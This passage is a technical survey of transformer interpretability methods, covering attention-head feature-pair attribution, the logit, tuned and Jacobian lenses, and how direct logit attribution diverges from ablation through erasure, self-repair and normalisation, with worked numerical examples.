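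With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score from one head expands into 10,000 feature pairs. The list is readable only if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It found that the weights between pairs were quite sparse and that one pair was much stronger than any other. An earlier paper, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a mask to remove pairs not needed to reproduce the attention pattern. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for small subspaces in which a head's queries and keys align.

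### Head loadings

To explain an edge this way, researchers first need to know which heads carry it, which is hard to compute in a transcoder graph. At every layer between two features, information can pass through any one of H heads or stay in the residual stream. Over L layers, this gives (H + 1)^L routes. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 371,000. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this, because their edges still span many layers.

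Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer so that each edge spans only one layer and no route along it passes through more than one head. Several heads in that layer can still carry the same edge in parallel.

They tried three ways of doing this. The first replaced attention layers with multi-token transcoders. Each feature in such a transcoder has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, as an earlier post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains. The second added sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. In both cases, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs, so the researchers chose the third, sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer.

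An edge between features in adjacent layers now has three parts, which pass through attention, through the MLP and directly along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each head's term is its head loading:

head loading = a_s a_t (v_s W_V W_O · v_t) × A_ts

where A_ts is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The loading is large if the head attends to the source and also turns the source feature into something that points towards the target feature. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a dot product of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. A second head with a dot product of 1 but an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.6.

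### Steering attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions suggested that they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had moved information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. Those heads attended from a first name to a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

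To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the later heads computed their attention, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

The intervention needed many heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's total. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head may start attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. A graph made from a run without interventions can't show this backup behavior.

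The second case was the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est', which asks for the opposite of "small". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that some heads reverse meanings. Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries these edges. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku much less likely to answer "grand" (large), and it began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

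In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed these features on the text of option B, and in further runs also added them to A or C, and the model's answer changed as expected under this explanation. They couldn't establish how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

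In another example, explaining the model's answer requires knowing which heads carry the edges, because the source features and a list of edges aren't enough. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly similar "banana" features feed into the judgement, but they lead to a "plausible properties" feature in the first and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. Different heads carry these two edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

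### Limits of the feature pairs

QK attribution explains the score for one position, but attention weights also depend on the scores of other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 5 and the only other position has 3, softmax gives "Sally" 88 percent of the attention. If the other position has 7, "Sally" gets 12 percent, even though the feature pairs behind its score of 5 are identical. Researchers can inspect the pairs for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions matter. The expansion into feature pairs also needs adjusting for models with rotary position encoding.

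When autoencoder features exist only in the residual stream, an edge through an MLP relies on a gradient, so it may not hold on a slightly different prompt. Transcoder features instead replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so their effects on one another are linear once attention is frozen.

### Extensions in 2026

Many newer graphs still leave out what causes attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, both treat attention as constant.

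*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that includes attention in the graph, using the low-rank sparse attention units of He and colleagues as nodes. For each unit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. These pairs explain the attention of the replacement units, but not necessarily that of the original heads.

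Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by training GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention connections. The retrained model used 0.22 percent of those connections, while its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. They then measured how much of each edge disappeared when they blocked every route through a given head. Explaining 90 percent of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model, and the analysis took minutes instead of hours. These results describe the retrained model, which may have come to compute things differently from the original.

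Their graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" only partly matches the one for Haiku. Five heads carry most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with over forty in the ordinary GPT-2. But the "opposite" features mainly influence the keys of these heads, whereas those Kamath and colleagues suppressed in Haiku acted on the query side.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows the feature pairs for any two positions in a text, along with a matching breakdown of what the head writes. In a poem, one Haiku head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted another line break. This output is easy to read as a token, but the rhyme that directed the head's attention appears only in the attention score.

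The same tool explained why, in a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The top feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a", which the later head used. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This fits other evidence that the head attends between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues still examine one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between positions.

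## Whether middle layers share the output's coordinates

People often take the words from a vocabulary projection as a description of what a head passes on to later layers, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer 10 as it does at the output. Later heads and neurons respond to the directions in their own weights, and the architecture doesn't force those to be the directions of output words. Direct logit attribution doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns only the final sum.

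### The tuned lens

The logit lens often works in the upper half of a model and fails below it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic show a typical case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that requires inferring "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

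In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. Their explanation, as Oskin (2026) summarises it in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, is that middle layers hold their contents in a rotated basis. The tuned lens therefore learns a matrix A and a bias b for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(A x + b))

Here x is the residual stream at that layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Training adjusts A and b to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

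In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token better than the other lenses at every depth. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix A had almost no effect in the first third of the model. When they removed the bias b, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same results there. Since b is the same for every text, the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came mostly from making some tokens more likely regardless of the input. If those layers had held the final prediction in rotated form, training should have found the rotation.

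In higher layers, the tuned lens has a different problem. Like the trained lenses for single heads described earlier, it learns to use any clue to the answer, whether or not the model uses that clue. On the Mars prompt, it ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the training with a derivative. If we change the stream slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the final stream changes at position t and at later positions t′. For small changes the relationship is linear, and the matrix that describes it is called the Jacobian. It is different for every text and every pair of positions, so the researchers averaged it:

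J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂ final stream at t′ / ∂ stream at layer ℓ, position t)

They used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. The Jacobian lens then applies the usual unembedding:

Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ x))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Treating J_ℓ as the identity is a good approximation near the top of the model, where few layers remain, and a worse one in earlier layers.

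Each token y also has a direction at each layer ℓ. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) includes the gain of the final normalisation in this direction, which is J_ℓᵀ u′_y in the notation used earlier. A stream vector that points along it makes the model more likely, on average, to produce token y now or later in the text.

The Paris and Rome example shows the effect of averaging. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 6, −1) when the neuron is on, and is the identity when it is off. For the head's output of (2, 1, 0), the first matrix gives the head's total effect, (2, 1, 6), and the second gives its direct effect, (2, 1, 0). If the neuron is on in half of all texts, the averaged matrix gives (2, 1, 3). The lens then ranks Rome above Paris by 3 to 2, although no single text gives those scores. If the neuron were on in fewer than a third of texts, the lens would rank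 Paris above Rome.

The direction for Rome also changes, from an unembedding vector of (0, 0, 1) to a perpendicular averaged direction of (0, 3, 0).

To compare the lenses, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six sets, the Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the two-step questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. On the two-step questions, removing the concept's Jacobian lens direction from the residual stream changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

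The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, worse even than the logit lens through most of the model. The researchers regard this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the aim is to see intermediate steps. But the tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the next token, so which lens is better depends on what it is used for.

Outside researchers have reproduced several of the findings on Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts. One reviewer noticed that when the average covers only the current position, the lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests. If so, much of the improvement comes from including a vector's effects at later positions, and less from correcting a change of coordinates between layers.

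### What survives the averaging

An average can differ greatly from everything that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models and found that their singular values differ. They then worked out which directions the average favours. For a direction v of length 1,

length of J v = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

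where a is the average size of the effect of a small push along v, ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a push along v moves the final stream by 3 in one text and by −1 in another, along the same line. The average size is 2, but the average effect is 1, so ρ_c is 0.5. If the second effect were −3, the lens would miss the direction entirely.

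The lens therefore favours directions that have the same effect in any text, and tends to miss those whose effect depends on the surrounding text, even if the model relies on them heavily.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer another account. If the stream vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and the final stream y is a function of x, then

average Jacobian = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹

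The right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from x. This would make the Jacobian lens a form of regression, like the tuned lens, and it would be puzzling that only one of them predicts the answer early.

Neither condition holds, which resolves the puzzle. Ostrow and colleagues point out that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The final stream also depends on positions in the text other than x. A coordinate that only correlates with what those positions contain will help a regression but have no effect on the derivative. Yan and colleagues found that the approximation gets worse towards the early layers of Qwen3-8B.

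They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they averaged only over the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest effects.

### Two directions for one word

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested whether a word's output direction and its Jacobian lens direction are interchangeable in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. Across 203 words, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The two directions are nearly orthogonal in the lower half of this model.

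The researchers gave the model prompts such as "Q: France / A:", after five examples that showed it should answer with the capital. They edited the stream in two ways. The first edit pushed it at the last position towards another answer, such as "Tokyo". The second replaced its component along the direction for "France", at the position of that word, with a component along the direction for "Japan". To estimate the largest effect the second edit could have, they copied the whole vector from a prompt that said "Japan".

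| Task | Push works from layer, output direction | Push works from layer, Jacobian direction | Swap success, Jacobian direction | Success when copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonym | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

In this table, a push "works" if it makes the new word the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items. At the layers where the Jacobian swaps worked best, swaps along the output directions succeeded in only 2 percent of cases on the first task and 16 percent on the second.

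Both sides of the dispute are partly right. A word written in the output's coordinates at layer 7 does reach the output, as expected when layers only add to the stream. This was a large intervention, though, because the added vector was as long as the stream vector itself. But when later layers of this model look up a country's capital, they rely on a different direction for that country. The logit lens can therefore show that a vector will promote "Japan" at the output without showing whether it makes the model reason about Japan.

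The last two rows of the table are a problem for the Jacobian lens. Copying the whole vector usually worked, so the stream at that position contained the word, but neither direction captured it. Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens ranked words with many dictionary senses worse than words with few, as the theory of Ostrow and colleagues would predict. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, while the effect of a word like "flat" depends on which sense is meant.

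### How much of the stream the lens can describe

Any stream vector can be written as a sum of lens directions, because there are more lens directions than dimensions, so it is more useful to measure how much a few of them can explain. Gurnee and colleagues looked for small sets of lens directions that, added together in positive amounts, come closest to each stream vector. Sets of about 25 explained more of the variance than random directions did, but the difference was never more than 10 percent of the total variance.

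At least 90 percent of the variance is therefore outside the lens. But variance is a poor guide to importance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the average weights heavily can explain any share of the variance.

For the main test of importance, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a vector for the concept. They then split this vector into a part made of the best 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

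Next they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped its choice for another. They kept the edits the same size for the lens part and the remainder. Swapping along the lens part brought the new word into the model's top five predictions in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Swapping along the pure lens directions for the two words succeeded in 88 percent. When the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, the remainder's success rate fell from 5 percent to zero.

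Part of this large difference is expected, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their average effect on output words and then measured their effect on an output word. Swapping a concept that isn't itself the answer is a better test. When the question asked for a fact about a country, swapping the country produced the right answer for the new country in 42 of 48 trials. For relations between numbers, none of the 48 swaps at the same strength worked, although the right answer often moved up the ranking. Braun and colleagues also found effects beyond single words. They subtracted lens directions for certainty from those for doubt, and steering models along the resulting direction made their answers hesitant even on simple questions.

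When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, so the model can evidently do those tasks with information that the lens doesn't capture. That information may include token position, which some heads write outside any word direction.

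The lens also has one direction per token, so it can't fully show a concept whose name takes several tokens. In one test scenario about blackmail, it could show only the fragment "black".

### Which layers hold readable words

The lens's word lists are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, the lists become sharper and the same words start to persist across neighbouring positions. From about 92 percent, the lists switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that only the layers between these two depths keep concepts in a form the model could put into words.

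All of those measurements use the lens, so they could reflect its limits rather than the model's. In one experiment without the lens, researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the residual stream at that position changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. The model's representations do change at that depth, but this doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing readable.

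A variant called the R-lens suggests that they do. It computes the same average as the Jacobian lens but treats some quantities as constant when taking derivatives, including the normalisation scale and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. It also halves the gradient along each of the two inputs to a gated neuron, as in the neuron circuits described earlier. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens lists "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens does so only from layer 14. The R-lens had no such advantage in the smallest models, but in most of the larger ones, deleting its directions also damaged two-step answers more than deleting Jacobian lens directions did. These results imply that at least some of the noise in early layers comes from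 the Jacobian lens itself.

### Connections to neurons and heads

If middle layers pass information along these word directions, the weights of later components should be tuned to them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this first for MLPs. They fed each direction on its own into the next layer's MLP and compared the length of the output with the length for random directions. Within the band, lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The output weights of single neurons produced outputs no longer than those for random directions.

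For each neuron, they also searched for the best match to its weights in a pool that was half lens directions and half weights of neurons in adjacent layers. Lens directions were the best match for about 15 percent of neurons before the band and for 60 to 65 percent within it.

Part of this follows from how the directions are made. The derivative passes backwards through every later neuron, and each one adds a multiple of its input weights. In the small example, while the neuron is on, the direction for Rome is (0, 6, −1), which is Rome's unembedding vector plus twice the neuron's input weights. Directions built partly from the input weights of later neurons are bound to match those neurons better than random directions do. The same is true for the weights of later heads.

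Connections to earlier components are better evidence, because J_ℓ contains nothing from the layers before ℓ. Here the researchers sorted sparse autoencoder features by how sharply the lens translates each one into a few words. Neurons in the preceding layer also tended to write along the features that translate most sharply, especially late in the band. The output weights of attention heads in that layer showed the same tendency.

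For heads, the researchers looked for any that relay these directions from one position to another. They scored each head in two ways:

- **Gain** is how long the head's output is for lens directions, compared with random ones.
- **Label preservation** is whether the OV matrix turns the direction for a word into something closer to that word's own direction than to those of other words.

They selected the 1 percent of heads in the band that did best on both. These heads scored far higher than the best heads for other sets of directions, including the same lens directions after a random rotation.

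Zeroing the selected heads changed what the lens showed. In the worst-affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 words at each position remained, compared with 86 percent when the researchers zeroed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a concept's direction to the stream during the user's message and asked the model what thought it detected. It named the concept in 54 percent of trials normally and in 9 percent without these heads.

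So some heads carry content that a word can name, and they carry it in the coordinates of the Jacobian lens. Composition with query and key weights was weaker, so the information that determines where heads attend seems to be less word-like than the information they move.

### Models trained to be legible

One could also try to settle the question by training a model whose components are readable from the start. Oskin trained transformers in which each MLP unit combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1, to compute either "A and B" or "A and not B". The value vectors of attention heads have the same form. A penalty pushes every detector towards 0 or 1.

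At first the penalty backfired. For a detector with value v and mean μ,

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A detector that is always 1 incurs no penalty, and training often produced such constant detectors. Setting a minimum variance for each detector fixed this. In the final model, 78 percent of the MLP detectors and 50 percent of the attention value channels were decisive and depended on the text. The model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one.

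Even so, the plain vocabulary projection failed in the middle layers. Oskin needed a tuned lens for each layer to read what the units wrote, and even then only about half of the MLP detectors had outputs that matched a category of words. The tuned lens also showed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did, but these results are hard to interpret because a tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it.

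Oskin deliberately constrained what the units detect but not the outputs. An earlier attempt to tie heads' outputs to the vocabulary had failed because the heads learned to promote common words regardless of the text. A different training method might succeed. But even a model trained for readability didn't keep its middle layers in the output's coordinates, so it would be odd to expect ordinary models to.

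### Applying the lens to one head's output

The Jacobian lens is linear up to the final normalisation, so we can apply it to a head's output h as easily as to the whole stream. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the lens's score for a token before softmax. Splitting that score by component, as in direct logit attribution, gives

share of the head in the lens score of y = (J h · u′_y) / r

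where r is the root mean square of the entries of J x, and x is the whole stream at that point. The shares of all components add up to the lens's score for the token, but this isn't the model's logit.

In most models, a head writes its output h to the stream before the MLP of its own layer, so J should be fitted to the stream between the layer's attention and its MLP. A lens fitted after the complete layer leaves out that MLP, and a lens fitted before the layer treats h as an input to the head that produced it.

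The resulting words reflect the later layers as well as the head, because J includes the effect of every later head and neuron, weighted by its average response. If later neurons usually turn a "France" direction into "Paris", a head that writes "France" may have "Paris" on its list. This combined effect may well be what we want to know, but those neurons might be inactive on the text being studied.

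The lens is least informative for heads whose effect depends on the text. The inhibition heads in the John and Mary circuit lower the logit of "John" in one sentence and of "Jack" in another, mostly by indicating where the repeated name first appeared. Averaged over a thousand ordinary texts, their output probably wouldn't single out any name, so the lens would give a vague list even though these heads strongly affect the answer.

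Like attribution patching, the Jacobian lens relies on derivatives, so it can be inaccurate for large changes. Attribution patching uses the gradient on the prompt under study, while the lens uses derivatives averaged over other texts and later positions. This average provides a fixed dictionary for interpreting any vector, but it isn't specific to the prompt.

Few studies apply the lens to the outputs that heads produce when the model runs. Adler and colleagues did so for a few outputs of one head in GPT-2 Small, as described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues instead applied it to the weights of four heads in Claude. One of these heads attends from British spellings to the names of Commonwealth countries. The lens gave "colour" and "centre" for its query weights and "Australian" and "Canadian" for its output weights, which fits the attention pattern. But the researchers ranked tokens by the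 size of the response and ignored its sign, so the list can't show whether the head promotes or suppresses "Australian".

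## Whether a head's direct effect stands for its whole effect

Direct logit attribution credits a logit entirely to the components that wrote it into the final stream, while ablation measures everything that changes when a head's output changes. The two can differ widely, as they did in the Paris and Rome example. Anyone who describes a head's role in the model by its direct effect assumes that such gaps are small or rare.

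McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the two quantities for a change in one component's output, where Y is the logit of the model's top answer:

total effect = Y(output changed, everything later recomputes) − Y(original run)

direct effect = Y(output changed, every other component keeps its original output) − Y(original run)

If we set a head's output to zero and hold the normalisation scale fixed, the direct effect equals the head's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed.

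McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the opposite, because removing a component also deprives later components of their input. Outside the late layers, the two effects were only weakly correlated.

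A single head's direct effect can be larger or smaller than its whole effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) found heads that add a lot to the right answer's logit, but mostly from parts of the text that don't contain the answer. Replacing their outputs with averages did no more harm than replacing those of random heads. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in Gemma that have zero direct effect and act only through later MLPs. Removing them still changed the model's preference between plus and minus.

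### Erasure

Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit, and a later head reads this output and subtracts 1.8 as a result. Attribution assigns a large contribution to each head, but removing the first head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.2.

Janiak et al. found a case like this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They tracked how much of a component's output b is still in the stream x at each later point:

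projection ratio = (x · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 while the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention step of layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of layer 2's eight heads write in the direction opposite to this output, and together they typically remove 91 percent of it. When the researchers subtracted the output from the six heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads are responding to it.

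Janiak et al. measured how much the early head and the erasing heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens across random text. For every unit that the early head appeared to add, the erasing heads removed 0.61 on average, and the correlation between the two contributions was −0.70.

The prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" shows how this can mislead. The model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives the early head a substantial share of that word's lead over "top". But when the researchers fed the head 300 pieces of unrelated text, its share hardly changed. The head raises "bottom" relative to "top" by about the same amount whatever its input, and later heads remove most of that contribution. Four other heads also had high attributions on such prompts, but their shares changed greatly when their input did. Comparing prompts with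 different right answers reveals the problem, because a constant push towards "bottom" can't help with all of them.

That result concerns one head in a very small model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals between the vectors that whole layers add to the stream, in seven families of open models. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), consecutive layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero if the vectors were independent and random. If they were independent draws from the layers' real outputs, a typical reversal would still be about a three-standard-deviation event.

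The reversal is a response to what the previous layer wrote. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancels the previous layer's contribution completely along some directions and adds about half as much again along others. MLPs do most of the cancelling, including cancelling the attention output just before them, while attention layers tend to reinforce one another. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several candidates and the next one removes the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this.

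These measurements cover layers, not heads, and they don't show how wrong any particular attribution is. But they are a reason for caution about older results, because much of the work on attention heads relies on GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern. Direct attribution may work better in GPT-2 than in most newer models.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues also found layers that add more to the answer when an earlier layer is missing, which they named the Hydra effect. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its outputs on other prompts, and attention layer 20 then raised the right answer's logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the replacement.

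In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the response, and almost all of that response came from MLPs. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause of backup behaviour, as was suspected when backup heads were discovered in GPT-2 Small and dropout was proposed as an explanation.

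Erasure and backup can give the same ablation result even though the component plays a different role in each. Suppose a component normally contributes 5 to a logit. In one model, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one wrote, so the total is 0 with or without the first component. In another, a later component adds 5 only when the first component's 5 is missing, so the total is always 5. Ablation gives a total effect of zero in both models. That result is accurate for the first model, where the component makes no difference to the answer, but it understates the component's role in an ordinary run of the second, where the component supplies the answer.

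Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In models of several sizes and families, many later heads showed some self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where their direct effect was highest.

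The amount of repair varied too much from token to token for a simple correction to work. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the lost effect, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the result of removing the head.

Some of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

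Another part involves no other component at all. If removing a head makes the final stream shorter, normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ as the scales before and after removal, and no other component changing,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss.

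Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. Zero ablation disturbs the normalisation scale most. For one head in Pythia-160M, it reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token they examined, compared with 91 percent of tokens for resample ablation.

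*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these causes in GPT-2 XL. It removes heads that retrieve a name from the text, then measures how much of the repair comes from heads that now suppress copied words less, from changes in all other components, and from normalisation.

### Counterweights

Removing a component gives only two measurements, with it and without it. These can't show whether a later component switches on when the first is missing or always responds in proportion to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes components in steps.

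They asked four instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step they measured how much each later unit, such as a neuron or one direction in a head's output, contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

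contribution = own part + γ × λ

λ is 1 in the normal run, −1 when the core neurons have the opposite statement's activation, and 0 halfway between the two. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight because it opposes the core neurons' signal.

For example, a unit with an own part of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 in the normal run and 1 at λ = 0. If an ablation happened to put λ at 0, this unit would look like a backup compensating for the ablation, although its rule is the same in both runs.

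Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well. In the name circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

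If most self-repair works this way, ablation measures a head's net effect roughly correctly, and direct attribution overstates it. The evidence is still narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues used one main task and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth. Three of the ten heads in the name circuit also didn't fit the pattern.

They also attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate implies. Much of the difference probably comes from the interventions, because removing a whole head often shrinks the residual stream's norm, while moving one or two neurons between two ordinary activations need not.

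### Credit for changing the length of the stream

Normalisation is also a problem for direct attribution, even when no later component responds to the head. If the final stream is (7, 1), the root mean square of its entries is 5, so the normalised stream is (1.4, 0.2). A token with the unembedding vector (1, 0) then has a logit of 1.4.

Suppose one head wrote (3.5, 0.5), which is half the stream and parallel to it. Its share of the logit is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, half of the total. Without the head, the stream is (3.5, 0.5) and the scale is 2.5, so the normalised stream is still (1.4, 0.2) and the logit is still 1.4.

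Comparing the scores of two tokens doesn't solve this problem. If the other token's vector is (0, 1), the first token leads by 1.2 with or without the head, even though the head directly contributes 0.6 to that lead.

The error can also go the other way. If the stream is (1, 7), the first token's logit is 1 / 5 = 0.2. A head that wrote (0, 6) has no share in that logit. Without the head, the stream would be (1, 1) and both the scale and the logit would be 1, so the head lowered the logit by 0.8.

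Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, renormalised, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. The average gap was 49 percent of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant normalisation scale, the gap disappeared, as it mathematically must. Because they compared single logits, part of the 49 percent may be a shift common to all tokens' logits, which doesn't change any probabilities.

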